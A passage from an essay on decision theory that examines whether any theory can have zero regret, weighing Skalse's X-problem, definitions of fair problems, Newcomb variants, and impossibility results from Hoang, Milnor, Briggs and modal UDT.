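The obvious response is to exclude the X-problem from the test. Skalse replies that this requires a principle, and that two natural candidates fail. A rule against unwinnable problems wouldn't exclude it, because a better choice than X's is available and followers of some rival make it. Nor would a rule against problems that punish people for holding a particular theory, since someone could fill the boxes without knowing who will choose or which theory she follows, and the chooser then gets whatever is in the box she takes.

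X's defenders also cannot use Lewis's reply from *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, that the larger prize was never available to them. In the X-problem, everyone has the same two boxes with the same contents, so a follower of X could have had the $2,000 by taking the other box. The comparison is therefore fair even on the causal reading, which excuses two-boxers.

To set up the X-problem, somebody only has to work out what X permits, and this must be possible if people can follow X at all. The problem doesn't need a predictor, so it avoids one reason some people dismiss Newcomb's problem, which is their doubt that anyone could predict choices so well.

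A tester could ban any problem whose description mentions a theory. But if X permits only the transparent box, the payoffs in the X-problem amount to a choice between $1,000 and $2,000, which nobody would call unfair. X's followers go wrong because of how they learn what the opaque box contains. If somebody told them that it held $2,000, a sensible theory would have them take it. A ban therefore has to depend on what the chooser is told as well as what her choices pay.

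The demand is hard to assess without a principle for deciding which problems are fair. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT does better than its competitors in all fair problems, but say a simple formal criterion of fairness would let them test this more systematically. They also say they do not know what it would mean, formally, for a decision theory to be optimal.

### Denying that the two people face the same problem

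One could instead say that X's followers and their rivals face different problems, so their winnings are no evidence of which theory is better. Schwarz imagines hosting a dinner where people with a record of endorsing CDT choose from a five-star menu, while those with a record of endorsing EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The CDT group eats better, but this isn't evidence for CDT.

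Skalse distinguishes three ways in which two people's situations can be equivalent:

- Physical equivalence: they have the same options, with the same consequences and the same utilities, in the same possible states.
- Experiential equivalence: they observe the same things before they choose.
- Epistemic equivalence: they give every proposition the same probability when they choose.

Schwarz's guests are not even physically equivalent, since they have different menus. In the X-problem, a follower of X and a follower of the rival theory Y have the same boxes and see the same things. But if each knows which theory she follows, they would draw different conclusions from taking the opaque box. X's follower would conclude that X permits taking it and that the box is empty, while Y's follower has no reason to conclude this from her own choice. They are therefore not epistemically equivalent, and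 anyone who thinks epistemic equivalence is what matters can say that X has not lost to Y in any single problem.

This response also affects Newcomb's problem. As Weatherson noted, followers of CDT and EDT who can predict their own choices have different expectations about box B. By this standard they are not in the same problem either, so CDT's regret there disappears. Skalse points out that people who can't predict their own choices might still be in the same problem, though it would be odd if one-boxers could claim to do better only than those people.

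Taken literally, epistemic equivalence would rule out far more comparisons. Two people who know that they follow different theories disagree about the proposition "I follow X", so we couldn't compare them in any problem. We couldn't even compare the follower of Maximin who declines both tennis bets with the person who takes both and wins £1. A defender of this response would have to count only disagreements about things that affect the payoffs, which would restore the comparison in the tennis example but not the one in Newcomb's problem.

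### Accepting that the right choice can earn less

X may be right to recommend the transparent box even though Y's followers earn more, just as it can be right not to buy a lottery ticket that later wins. Skalse replies that the lottery is a poor comparison because X's follower has information that logically determines what is in the box.

Skalse thinks there is a better argument for this response. If X permitted the opaque box, its followers could end up with nothing, so X should recommend the transparent one. But Y's follower makes no mistake when she takes the opaque box and collects $2,000. It is then rational for one person to take $1,000 and for another, with the same aims and facing the same boxes, to take $2,000, so what is rational for a person depends on which theory she follows. He doesn't see how to spell this out, and suspects it amounts to saying that the two people face different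 problems.

Anyone who gives this response gives up the demand for zero regret, because she accepts that a theory can be right even when a rival earns more. Two-boxers have always said this about CDT. A defender of FDT who says it about the FDT-problem needs to explain why the same defense doesn't work for CDT in Newcomb's problem.

Her explanation is that if CDT had recommended one-boxing, the predictor would usually have filled box B and CDT's followers would have been far richer, whereas no other recommendation by FDT would have made its followers richer in the FDT-problem. She could therefore replace zero regret with a weaker demand, that a theory's followers would never have been better off if it had recommended something else. CDT fails this in Newcomb's problem, and FDT passes it in the FDT-problem. A two-boxer will object that the weaker demand lets the contents of box B vary with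 the theory. She and Greene disagreed over the same question of what to vary. It is also unclear whether any theory could meet the weaker demand in every problem, because a theory's advice in one problem can affect what its followers receive in another.

### Paying people for what they would do elsewhere

A post on the forum LessWrong, *How can we compare decision theories?*, begins with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose again and again whether to cooperate or defect. No strategy does best against every opponent. To do best against someone who always defects, a player must never cooperate, and so must defect in the first round. But a player who defects in the first round does worse than they could have against someone who cooperates until the other player defects, and then never cooperates again. The post asks whether the same is true of decision theories.

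If theories A and B really differ, they must recommend different options in at least one problem, which the post calls Scenario 1. In Scenario 2, a being called Omega offers you two envelopes and lets you take one. The right envelope holds $1,000. Omega has simulated you in Scenario 1 and put $1,000,000 in the left envelope if you chose what B recommends, or nothing if you didn't. Followers of B get $1,000,000, and followers of A get $1,000.

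Unlike the X-problem, this set-up gives different people different opportunities, so a follower of A, who finds the left envelope empty, can use Lewis's reply. The set-up therefore does not show that A loses on the causal way of comparing people.

Someone could write a rule that matches X everywhere except in the X-problem, where it takes the other box. If nothing else in the test depended on that choice, the new rule would dominate X. But a Scenario 2 that pays a million dollars for choosing as X does in the X-problem would make X's followers much richer than the new rule's. More generally, Omega can reward A's choice in Scenario 1 as easily as B's. If the test includes both versions of Scenario 2, and followers of both theories would take a full envelope rather than $1,000, neither theory dominates the other and the test excludes nothing.

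Commenters on the post objected that the simulated person knows nothing about Scenario 2. They argued that if she loses a million dollars because she could not foresee how Omega would use her choice, her lack of information is to blame, not her theory. One compared the construction to a being who asks which of two colours you prefer and pays you if you happen to share his taste.

Another reply was that a person's choice in Scenario 1 should depend on how likely she thinks each scenario is. Suppose A's option is worth $100 more than B's in Scenario 1. A policy of choosing B's option costs $100 in Scenario 1 and gains $999,000 in Scenario 2. If she is certain to face Scenario 1, the policy is worthwhile if she thinks she has more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of also facing Scenario 2. But she might be just as likely to meet a being who pays a million dollars for choosing A's option, in which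 case the two possibilities cancel out.

Both replies defend theories that do well on average, given reasonable beliefs. Neither shows that any theory has zero regret. The post concludes that one theory can be better than another only for a certain class of problems.

### Dividing $10 with a copy of yourself

A bargaining game shows that a theory can fall short even if nobody simulates it in some other problem. Two players each name a positive whole number of dollars. If the amounts add up to $10 or less, each player gets the amount they named, and otherwise neither gets anything.

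Suppose a follower of X plays against an exact copy of herself. The two can never receive more than $10 in total, and because they are in the same position, they must do equally well on average. So she cannot average more than $5, whatever X recommends.

Now replace her with a rock that has "$9" painted on it. Her copy can get at most $1 against the rock, by naming $1. If the copy does so, the rock gets $9 in a game where a follower of X would have averaged at most $5. If X instead tells its followers to resist such rocks by naming more than $1, they get nothing when they meet one, while people who give in get $1.

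X could prescribe that its followers give in with some probability *r* less than 1, which would make it less advantageous to be a rock.

- When the opponent is a follower of X, the rock averages $9 × *r*, which is at least 9*r* − 5 dollars more than X's own followers get.
- When the opponent is the rock, people who always name $1 get 1 − *r* dollars more than X's followers do.

Raising *r* makes the first of these larger and the second smaller. Both are 40 cents when *r* is 0.6. For any other value of *r*, one of them is more than 40 cents, so every theory has a regret of at least 40 cents in one of the two games.

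This example is easier to dismiss as unfair than Skalse's. The copy gives in to the rock because the rock can't do anything else. If a follower of X noticed this and resolved to name $9 whatever happened, her copy could tell that she had done so to exploit it, and might refuse to give in. Her payoff would then depend on why she named $9 as well as on her naming it. But it would be hard to ban every game against an opponent who thinks as you do, since the prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins is a standard example in arguments against CDT.

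### Hoang's theorem

*Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (Hoang, 2020) proves an impossibility result that involves no rival theory. Hoang divides an agent called Alice into two parts: Emma, who forms beliefs by the laws of probability, and Dan, who makes the decisions. Emma prefers a decision if her expected reward given that Dan makes it is at least as large as her expected reward given any alternative. EDT maximises this conditional expected reward.

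Emma must never be completely certain what Dan will do because, as Lewis also noted, EDT can't be applied to options with a probability of zero. Hoang considers this uncertainty realistic, because even if Emma had just inspected Dan, he might change slightly before deciding.

According to the theorem, for any number *n* of options, there is a problem in which Emma must think it at least 1 − 1/*n* likely that Dan will decide badly by her own standard.

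1. Dan has to choose one of *n* closed boxes. Emma has some credence that he will choose the first, some credence that he will choose the second, and so on.
2. These credences add up to 1, so at least one of them is no higher than 1/*n*.
3. Omega, who knows Emma's credences, puts a reward in the first box for which this is true and leaves the others empty.
4. Emma can work out which box that is. She thinks there is at most a 1/*n* chance that Dan will choose it, so she thinks it at least 1 − 1/*n* likely that he will choose an empty box.

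For example, with four boxes and credences of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the reward goes in the third box, and Emma is 80% confident that Dan will miss it. If she is only nearly certain that Omega knows her credences, the bound is slightly lower.

The theorem concerns what Emma can expect, so Dan may still choose the right box. It rules out an agent who can be confident in advance, in every problem, that she will make the choice she herself considers best. It doesn't show that followers of some other theory would do better, so on its own it doesn't rule out even zero regret.

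Hoang explains why the theorem does not apply to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal decision-maker. In Hutter's framework, the reward for a decision cannot depend on how confident AIXI was of making it, so Omega's trick is impossible. Hoang considers this restriction unrealistic, because real agents are part of the world and others can study them. A tester who wants some theory to pass could adopt a similar restriction, but it would exclude some problems people might actually face.

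Hoang concludes that a decision procedure can often choose what one expects to be best, but that no procedure can always do so. He compares the theorem to the "no free lunch" theorems about learning, which suggest that no single property identifies good ways of learning from data. People defend Bayesian reasoning by listing many attractive properties and proving that only Bayesian methods have some of them. Hoang suggests that decision theorists might do the same.

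### Milnor's incompatible requirements

Milnor had already taken this approach to choices in which a person has no probabilities for the states. In the version of his study published in 1954, he listed ten requirements that a rule for ranking options might meet. Six of them cannot all hold together:

- Ordering: the rule ranks all the options, and the ranking is transitive.
- Symmetry: relabelling the options or the states makes no difference.
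- Domination: an option that is better than another in every state ranks higher.
- Row Adjunction: adding a new option does not change the order of the old ones.
- Column linearity: adding the same amount to every option's value in one state does not change the order.
- Column duplication: splitting a state into two identical states does not change the order.

Milnor showed that only the Laplace rule, which ranks options by their plain average over the states, meets the first five conditions. It violates the sixth, column duplication, so no rule meets all six.

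A small example shows the conflict. Option P is worth 8 in one state and 2 in the other, and option Q is worth 1 and 7. By symmetry, P is as good as an option worth 2 and 8, which beats Q in both states, so P ranks above Q. If we duplicate the second state, P is worth 8, 2, 2 and Q is worth 1, 7, 7. By column linearity, we can add 2 to both options in the second state and subtract 2 from both in the third without changing their order. P is then worth 8, 4, 0 and Q is worth 1, 9, 5. By symmetry, Q is as good as an option worth 9, 5, 1, which beats P in every state, so Q now ranks above P. This contradicts the requirement that duplicating a state leave the order unchanged.

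Each familiar rule lacks some desirable property. The Hurwicz rule, which Milnor also studied, scores an option by a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes.

| Rule | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Laplace | column duplication |
| Maximin | column linearity |
| Hurwicz | column linearity, and (except where it coincides with maximin) the requirement that tossing a coin between two equally good options is no worse than either |
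| Minimax regret | Row Adjunction |

A simple example reproduces maximin's failure. Maximin ranks an option worth 2 in both states above one worth 1 in the first state and 3 in the second. If everyone receives an extra 10 in the first state whatever they choose, the higher-ranked option becomes worth 12 and 2, the other becomes worth 11 and 3, and maximin reverses its ranking.

Gustafsson's theorem about splitting states is closely related. It doesn't require column linearity, but it does require the stronger kind of dominance, which allows ties in some states. He concludes that dependence on how one divides up the states is no reason to single out the Laplace rule for criticism, because every plausible rule shares it. The same point applies to zero regret. If every theory loses to some rival in its own X-problem, FDT's loss in the FDT-problem is no reason to single out FDT.

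Neither theorem counts directly against CDT, EDT or FDT, whose followers assign probabilities to the states. The theorems restrict only a tester who ranks theories without weighting the problems.

### Briggs's voters

In *Decision-Theoretic Paradoxes as Voting Paradoxes*, Briggs (2010) argues for a limit that does apply to theories that use probabilities. Briggs considers EDT, CDT and Ralph Wedgwood's benchmark theory, which scores an option in each state by how far it is above or below a benchmark for that state. EDT seems to give bad advice in medical cases like the smoking lesion problem, and CDT in cases described by Egan, where choosing an act is evidence that the act will do harm. In other cases, only benchmark theory seems to be mistaken.

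Briggs explains this by treating a decision rule as a voting rule. The voters are the agent's possible future selves, one for each option, each with the beliefs she would have after choosing it. In Newcomb's problem, the self who has one-boxed is 99% confident that box B is full, and the self who has two-boxed is 1% confident. The two selves value the options as follows.

| | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
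|---|---|---|
| The self who has one-boxed | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| The self who has two-boxed | $10,000 | $11,000 |

Both selves would prefer two-boxing. EDT still recommends one-boxing, because it uses each self's valuation of only the option she chose, and so compares $990,000 for one-boxing with $11,000 for two-boxing. CDT averages the selves' valuations of each option, giving more weight to a self the agent thinks she is more likely to become. Since both selves value two-boxing more, CDT recommends it.

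With three options, the selves can disagree in a way that is familiar from elections. Suppose a predictor rewards people for doing something he didn't expect, and that the agent's three possible selves would rank the options like this:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| The self who has chosen A | B | C | A |
| The self who has chosen B | C | A | B |
| The self who has chosen C | A | B | C |

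Two of the three selves prefer B to C, two prefer C to A, and two prefer A to B, so for each option, a majority prefers some other option. Whatever the agent does, she becomes someone who ranks her own choice last. Briggs argues that the counterexamples to the three theories have the structure of voting paradoxes, and that no decision rule can do everything we want, just as no voting rule can.

Some readers have objected that we shouldn't always defer to our future selves. Someone who takes up a dangerous drug may later be glad that she did, but her being glad doesn't make it a good idea. This objection doesn't apply to Briggs's main cases, in which a choice changes what a person believes but not what she wants. A more serious difficulty is that the result depends on requirements about how the selves' votes should count. A one-boxer who thinks the unanimous vote in Newcomb's problem should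 not bind her can reject a requirement that she follow it.

Under this result, no rule satisfies all of Briggs's requirements in every possible case. It does not show that followers of one theory end up poorer than followers of another, and Briggs thinks the conflict rarely arises. According to the "tickle defence", a person who already knows her own beliefs and desires learns nothing more about the world from her choice. Her possible selves then have the same beliefs and vote the same way, and she should make the same choice under all three theories.

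## Choosing the problems a theory is tested on

Anyone can make a theory look bad by inventing a problem that penalizes people for following it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this is true of their own theory, FDT. They imagine a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 to people she expects to follow EDT and nothing to anyone else. Followers of FDT end up poorer than followers of EDT, but this is no evidence about who makes better decisions. Defenders of the requirement therefore apply it only to fair problems, and need a way to tell which problems are fair.

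### Definitions of a fair problem

Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in that problem. They count a reward for predicted behaviour as a reward for behaviour, so Newcomb's problem is fair, because the predictor fills box B for anyone he expects to one-box, whatever her reasons. The mind reader's offer is unfair because a follower of FDT gets nothing, no matter what she does.

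A short LessWrong entry, *fair problem class*, gives a wider definition. In a fair problem, payoffs can depend on an agent's choices and on her policy (what she would do in each situation she might face), but not directly on the procedure she uses to choose. For example, it is fair to pay $10 to anyone who chooses X, but not to pay only those who choose X because it comes first in the alphabet.

A mind reader's offer of $1,000,000 to anyone who would two-box in Newcomb's problem can be fair by one definition and unfair by the other. She pays people for their policy, so the offer is fair by the wider definition if a policy includes what someone would do in other problems. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude the offer because she punishes people for what they do in a different problem.

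But they can't ignore what people would do in situations that never arise. When both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, the predictor fills box B only for people who would leave the $1,000 behind if they saw two full boxes. A woman looking at an empty box B has lost a million dollars because of what she would have done if it had been full. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the full box and the empty box as parts of one problem. Their definition therefore depends on where one problem ends and another begins, and they give no rule for deciding that.

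Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a game that meets their definition of fairness but seems unfair to them. Somebody makes a copy of Fiona, who follows FDT, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses, while followers of other theories might win. As in Skalse's X-problem, what a person gets depends only on what she does. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest comparing Fiona's result with that of Carl, who follows CDT, in a game that punishes people for acting like Carl. They do not know how to find such a counterpart for every problem, or whether one always exists.

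| What people are paid for | Yudkowsky and Soares | *fair problem class* |
|---|---|---|
| Predictably one-boxing in this problem | fair | fair |
| Following EDT | unfair | unfair |
| Being disposed to two-box in some other problem | unfair | fair, if policies cover other problems |
| Acting differently from a copy of Fiona | fair as worded | fair |

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) want a formal procedure that identifies the best act available to an agent in all settings, so that designers of AI systems know what their systems should approximate. This standard does not mention fairness. It compares an act with the agent's other options instead of comparing her winnings with a rival's. If a mind reader pays only followers of EDT, all the options open to a follower of FDT are worth the same, so FDT has not misidentified the best one.

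Soares and Fallenstein hold that Newcomb's problem still counts against CDT by this standard, because CDT recommends a low-scoring act where a high score is possible. A two-boxer will deny that a higher score was possible once the predictor had left. The standard cannot yet settle this disagreement because, as Soares and Fallenstein admit, there is no satisfactory theory yet of what would have happened if an agent had chosen differently.

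### Is Newcomb's problem fair?

Two-boxers have long said that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the complaint with "alphabetical decision theory", which picks whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Agents who follow it usually do badly, but they do very well if a reliable predictor rewards them and punishes everyone else. A causal decision theorist can say that Newcomb's problem favours EDT and FDT in the same way.

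They reply that we already know from other problems that alphabetical decision theory gives bad advice, and that the smoking lesion problem gives us a reason to distrust EDT. If either theory does well on an isolated problem, it is therefore reasonable to explain its success by saying that the problem rewards irrationality. Used alone against FDT, this explanation assumes that one-boxing is irrational, which is the point in dispute. They add that the predictor responds only to what he expects people to do. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* makes the same distinction between rewarding people for what they would do and rewarding them for why they would do it.

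A commenter on another LessWrong post, *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, gives a better version of the two-boxer's complaint. The commenter argues that the most useful option is the one with the best effects, so usefulness is a causal notion. Newcomb's predictor punishes people for picking the most useful option in their situation, which means punishing exactly those who choose by causal expected utility. On a reasonable definition of fairness, the commenter says, this is unfair.

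"Exactly those" is too strong. Someone with no theory who two-boxes out of greed will usually find box B empty too, and a CDT follower who bound herself to one-box before the prediction will usually find it full. The commenter can still say that the predictor punishes the most useful act, but a one-boxer thinks that act is one-boxing, so the two of them would first have to agree about which theory is right.

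The same commenter accepts prisoner's dilemmas as fair test problems, which makes it hard to exclude Newcomb's problem. As Yudkowsky and Soares note, Lewis showed in 1979 that a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the prediction.

### Newcomb's Revenge and Newcomb's Apology

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* defends FDT against the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who had used Newcomb's Revenge as a counterexample. In that problem, a being called Omicron lets you take or leave $1,000. He also simulates you in Newcomb's problem and gives you $1,000,000 if you would take the $1,000 there. The post responds with a reversed version, Newcomb's Apology, in which the million goes to people who would leave the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem.

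In both problems, you may as well take the $1,000 in front of you, since this has no effect on the million. Followers of FDT and CDT both do so. The post assumes perfect predictions and proposes giving each problem a weight. If the weights *n*, *r* and *a* add up to 1, the scores are as follows.

| Problem | Weight | FDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | *n* | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Newcomb's Revenge | *r* | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
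| Newcomb's Apology | *a* | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

FDT's weighted score minus CDT's is $999,000 × *n* − $1,000,000 × *r* + $1,000,000 × *a*. Dividing by a million shows that FDT leads when 0.999*n* + *a* is greater than *r*. Three sets of weights give different results:

| *n* | *r* | *a* | FDT's average | CDT's average | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | $600,800 | $401,000 | FDT, by $199,800 |
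| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | $500,800 | $501,000 | CDT, by $200 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | $500,500 | $501,000 | CDT, by $500 |

The post concludes that Revenge and Apology cancel out, so only the fair problem matters and FDT wins. But they cancel out only if *r* and *a* are about equal. How close they must be depends on *n*, because CDT leads once *r* exceeds *a* by more than 0.999*n*. If Newcomb's problem is so contrived that it deserves a weight of 0.001, CDT leads once *r* is about 0.001 greater than *a*.

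The author argues for equal weights from symmetry, since each problem is the other with the reward reversed. But two events can have mirror-image descriptions without being equally likely. There is some reason to think *a* is larger, since people looking for business partners often reward those they expect to pass up money, and it is hard to see why anyone would pay people for being two-boxers. That would help FDT, but the argument would then rest on what people reward instead of on symmetry.

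Revenge also involves deception, which is another reason the post sets it aside. In the post's basic class of problems, the agent knows everything about the situation in advance, including what simulations of her there might be. If a follower of FDT knew that Omicron would use her answer to Newcomb's problem in this way, she would two-box in both places and collect $1,001,000. She loses only because her simulated self believes she is facing the ordinary problem.

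If a test allows deception, even an absurd theory can win. The author imagines telling people that option A pays $10 and option B pays nothing, when the reverse is true. Followers of CDT, EDT and FDT all choose A and get nothing. Followers of "Bad Decision Theory", who do the opposite of whatever CDT recommends, choose B and get $10.

One commenter agreed that the real person should have accurate information but saw no reason why the simulated one must. If the simulated person knows that the real one is facing Revenge, she can work out that she is a simulation, and her answer is a poor guide to what the real person would do. The author replied that she only needs to know that she might be a simulation, and how likely this is. Suppose a small Newcomb's problem has prizes of $1 and $1,000, and a version of Revenge with prizes of $1 million and $1 billion uses the answer to it. A follower of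 FDT who cares equally about both problems will two-box in the small one, because one-boxing there could cost her a billion dollars. The author concludes that FDT has no definite answer to the small problem until somebody specifies which other problems to consider and how to weight them.

This reply affects the table of scores. Suppose a follower of FDT knows *n*, *r* and *a* when she decides what to do in Newcomb's problem. One-boxing is better for her overall when 0.999*n* + *a* is greater than *r*, which is exactly when FDT leads in the table. When *r* is greater, she two-boxes and gets the same scores as a follower of CDT, so she never falls behind. Over these three problems, the weights can therefore count against FDT only if they differ from the agent's own probabilities.

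Accurate information can help followers of CDT too, as another commenter pointed out. Suppose a woman thinks she might be the predictor's simulation, and she cares about the real person's winnings. If she is the simulation, her one-boxing causes the predictor to fill the box. One-boxing therefore gains $1,000,000 if she is simulated and costs $1,000 if she is real, so CDT recommends it if her credence that she is the simulation is more than 1 in 1,001. Followers of both theories then one-box, and the three problems no longer distinguish the theories. A defender of FDT who insists that everyone know about possible simulations may therefore be unable to use Newcomb's problem as evidence against CDT, at least where the predictor works by simulation.

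### A predictor weaker than the agent

Agent Simulates Predictor is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has enough computing power to simulate the predictor and find out what he predicted. Once she knows, the contents of box B seem settled, and taking both boxes gains her another $1,000. The predictor cannot simulate her, but he can tell from general reasoning that an agent like her will two-box, so he leaves box B empty. A simpler agent who obviously always one-boxes gets $1 million.

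Chris Leong questioned whether this problem is fair in a LessWrong post, *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem*. He accepts Newcomb's problem as fair because the prediction depends only on the decision a person makes. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the predictor may make mistakes about agents whose procedures are too complex for him, so two people who would both one-box might get different amounts. The problem looks unfair by that standard, since the payoff can depend on how a person reaches her decision.

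He received conflicting answers. One person had defined three classes of fair problems for theories like FDT, none of which includes this one, and thought it unfair in spirit too. Another imagined a long series of such games in which the predictor knows the earlier results. The predictor would eventually learn the agent's policy, whatever procedure produced it, so only her policy would matter. The series therefore looks fair, but it is a different problem, because one-boxing now makes later predictions more favourable. A follower of CDT who cares about later rounds could then also have a reason to one-box.

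A third answer is that a problem is fair if it captures some aspect of a real one. The answerer believed that Gary Drescher had meant his problem Agent Simulates Predictor to capture something about bargaining. Soares and Fallenstein describe bargaining of this kind, in which a human and a powerful agent play much the same game as the earlier one about dividing $10. The human has heard that the agent is an excellent predictor, so he writes 9 and trusts the agent to foresee this and write 1. The human gets $9 and the agent $1. Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that being better at prediction can leave an agent worse off.

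In the discussion of Leong's question, a commenter asked why anyone should define a class of fair problems that excludes a solvable one. He thought some theory could do well in Agent Simulates Predictor without doing worse elsewhere. Leong suspected that doing well there would mean doing badly on other problems. The commenter replied that if one theory does well on problems like Agent Simulates Predictor and another does well on the rest, a third theory could consist of working out which kind of problem one faces and then applying whichever of the two does well on it.

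This is the patchwork rule again, and it works only if other people treat its followers as they would treat followers of the theory it copies. A weak predictor might not, because the combined procedure is more complex and so harder to predict. Still, the commenter may be right about the boxes, since the predictor gains nothing by leaving box B empty, and an agent who could commit to one-boxing in a way he understood would get the million. Leong's suspicion fits the bargaining game better, because every theory has some regret there, as the rock example showed.

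### Proving that a theory does best in a restricted class

A defender can also choose a class of problems and prove that a theory does as well as possible within it. Benja Fallenstein did this for a form of updateless decision theory (UDT), a relative of FDT that Wei Dai proposed in 2009. As Soares and Fallenstein explain, a follower of UDT picks the best policy without first updating on what she has observed, and then follows it. Like a follower of FDT, she also reasons that if the output of her procedure were different, everything that depends on it would be different too.

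Fallenstein's result concerns modal UDT, Vladimir Slepnev's version of the theory for problems without probabilities. It represents agents and problems as formulas in a logic of what formal arithmetic can prove. An agent cannot simulate the problem she is in, so her choice depends only on what she can prove about it. The result covers "provably extensional" problems, in which one can prove that any two agents who choose the same act get the same outcome. Newcomb's problem qualifies if the predictor runs an exact copy of the agent's procedure, since everyone who one-boxes then gets $1,000,000 and everyone who two-boxes gets $1,000.

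*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves that modal UDT does at least as well as any rival theory in the same framework on a provably extensional problem. The proof assumes that modal UDT's axioms are true and can prove what the rival does and what outcome it gets.

1. Modal UDT considers the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it goes through the acts, looking for a proof that taking that act would lead to that outcome. It takes the first act for which it finds one.
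2. Its axioms prove that the rival takes some act, say the third, and gets some outcome, say the second best.
3. Since the problem is provably extensional, the axioms also prove that modal UDT would get the second-best outcome by taking the third act.
4. The search therefore stops there or earlier. If it stops earlier, it has found a proof of an outcome at least as good.
5. The axioms are true, so modal UDT really does get the outcome it has proved.

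A strong enough assumption about the consistency of arithmetic can serve as the extra axioms, so they don't have to describe the particular problem. But no single version of modal UDT has strong enough axioms for every problem in the class. For each version, there is a counterpart of Skalse's X-problem that gives the best outcome to anyone who acts differently from that version and the second-best outcome to anyone who acts the same. A version with stronger axioms can get the best outcome in that problem, but not in its own counterpart. The theorem therefore guarantees that for each problem some version does as well as possible, but not that any one version has zero regret across the class.

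The guarantee also fails outside the class. Suppose one problem pays an agent if arithmetic can prove that she takes act A, and another pays her if arithmetic can prove that she takes act B. Always taking A wins in the first problem, and always taking B wins in the second, but no theory of this kind wins in both. To win in both, arithmetic would have to prove that she chooses differently in the two problems. But her choice depends only on what is provable, and if arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so she would find the same proofs in both problems and choose the same act. A proof that she chooses differently would therefore also prove that arithmetic is consistent, and Gödel showed that consistent arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. The weaker predictor in Agent Simulates Predictor also has to reason about the agent instead of running her procedure, so the theorem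 does not apply to that problem either.

### Weighting problems by how likely people are to meet them

The commenter who objected to excluding Agent Simulates Predictor proposed looking for the theory that makes the best trade-offs across the problems we, or the AI systems we build, will face. With this approach, a tester doesn't need to define fairness. The mind reader who pays only followers of EDT stays in the test, but with a tiny weight because nobody is likely to meet her.

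*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* argues that FDT does well on realistic problems too, and uses Parfit's hitchhiker as an example. A driver finds a woman dying in the desert and will take her to town if she agrees to pay him on arrival. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the price is $1,000, the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy, and being left to die is as bad as losing $1,000,000. Once she is in town, paying gains her nothing, so followers of CDT and EDT would not pay. If they know this about themselves, they cannot honestly promise to pay, and their expected loss is $990,000. A follower of FDT pays, and her expected loss is $10,990. The post gives another case with the same structure, in which an employer will hire only people he expects to work hard.

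A commenter doubted that FDT would recommend paying a human driver. Such a driver reads facial expressions and doesn't run anything like the passenger's decision procedure, so his judgement may be related to her choice as the lesion is to smoking. Someone replied that a human may be a poor predictor of FDT in the abstract but a fairly good predictor of another human who is trying to follow it. Settling this requires a general method for working out what depends on a decision procedure's output. FDT still lacks one, so its score in some of the most realistic problems is uncertain.

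The weights also depend on what kind of agent is making the decision. According to the post, FDT was originally meant for reasoning about AIs that could inspect each other's source code. Such agents might often meet accurate predictors, but another commenter thought humans were unlikely to. So one theory could rank first for computer programs and another for people.

A further difficulty is that the theory a person follows can affect which problems she faces. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who has information that would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each if it came out. She can start a program that sends the victim a letter and publishes the information unless the victim pays her $1,000 within a day. She starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Followers of CDT and EDT pay, and followers of FDT refuse. Suppose she always predicts correctly that payers will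 pay, but has a 0.09% chance of wrongly predicting that a refuser will pay.

| Where the problem starts | Average loss of those who pay | Average loss of those who refuse |
|---|---|---|
| When the blackmailer makes her prediction | $1,000 | $900 |
| When the letter arrives | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

FDT does terribly if a tester weights the problem of receiving a blackmail letter by how often people receive one, and uses the same weight for every theory. This is misleading, because FDT's followers hardly ever receive one. The tester should instead weight situations that arise equally often whichever theory people follow, such as meeting a potential blackmailer. FDT then does slightly better than its rivals. A follower of CDT will object that someone holding the letter still has to decide what to do, and that refusing will now cost her $999,000 more than paying.

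## Counting a bad recommendation against a theory

The causal decision theorist who says that refusing the blackmailer costs $999,000 is no longer comparing anybody's average results. She is pointing to one act and calling it irrational. Philosophers have often chosen between theories in this way. As Egan wrote in *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (2005), he and many others came to accept CDT because they thought EDT endorsed irrational acts in a range of examples. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

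1. In this problem, act A is irrational.
2. Theory T recommends A.
3. So T is wrong.

If the premises are true, so is the conclusion, because a correct theory can't recommend an irrational act in any problem. One case is enough, even without a rival theory that does better, but the critic has to know that the first premise is true.

### How to tell that an act is irrational

One way to support the first premise is to point to what the agent loses by performing the act. This is convincing when the act makes the agent lose something however things turn out. In other cases both sides can cite the payoffs, as in a problem that Yudkowsky and Soares use against EDT.

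A woman has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A perfect predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and whether she would pay him $1,000 if he wrote to ask for it. He writes to her only if she has no termites and would pay, or has termites and would refuse. His letter truthfully explains all this. If she follows EDT, she pays when she receives the letter, because paying would show that she has no termites. Yudkowsky and Soares say the rational act is to refuse, since paying does not affect whether she has termites.

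Suppose that one house in a hundred has termites. The average losses are then as follows.

| | Those who would pay | Those who would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| All homeowners | $10,990 | $10,000 |
| Those who receive the letter | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

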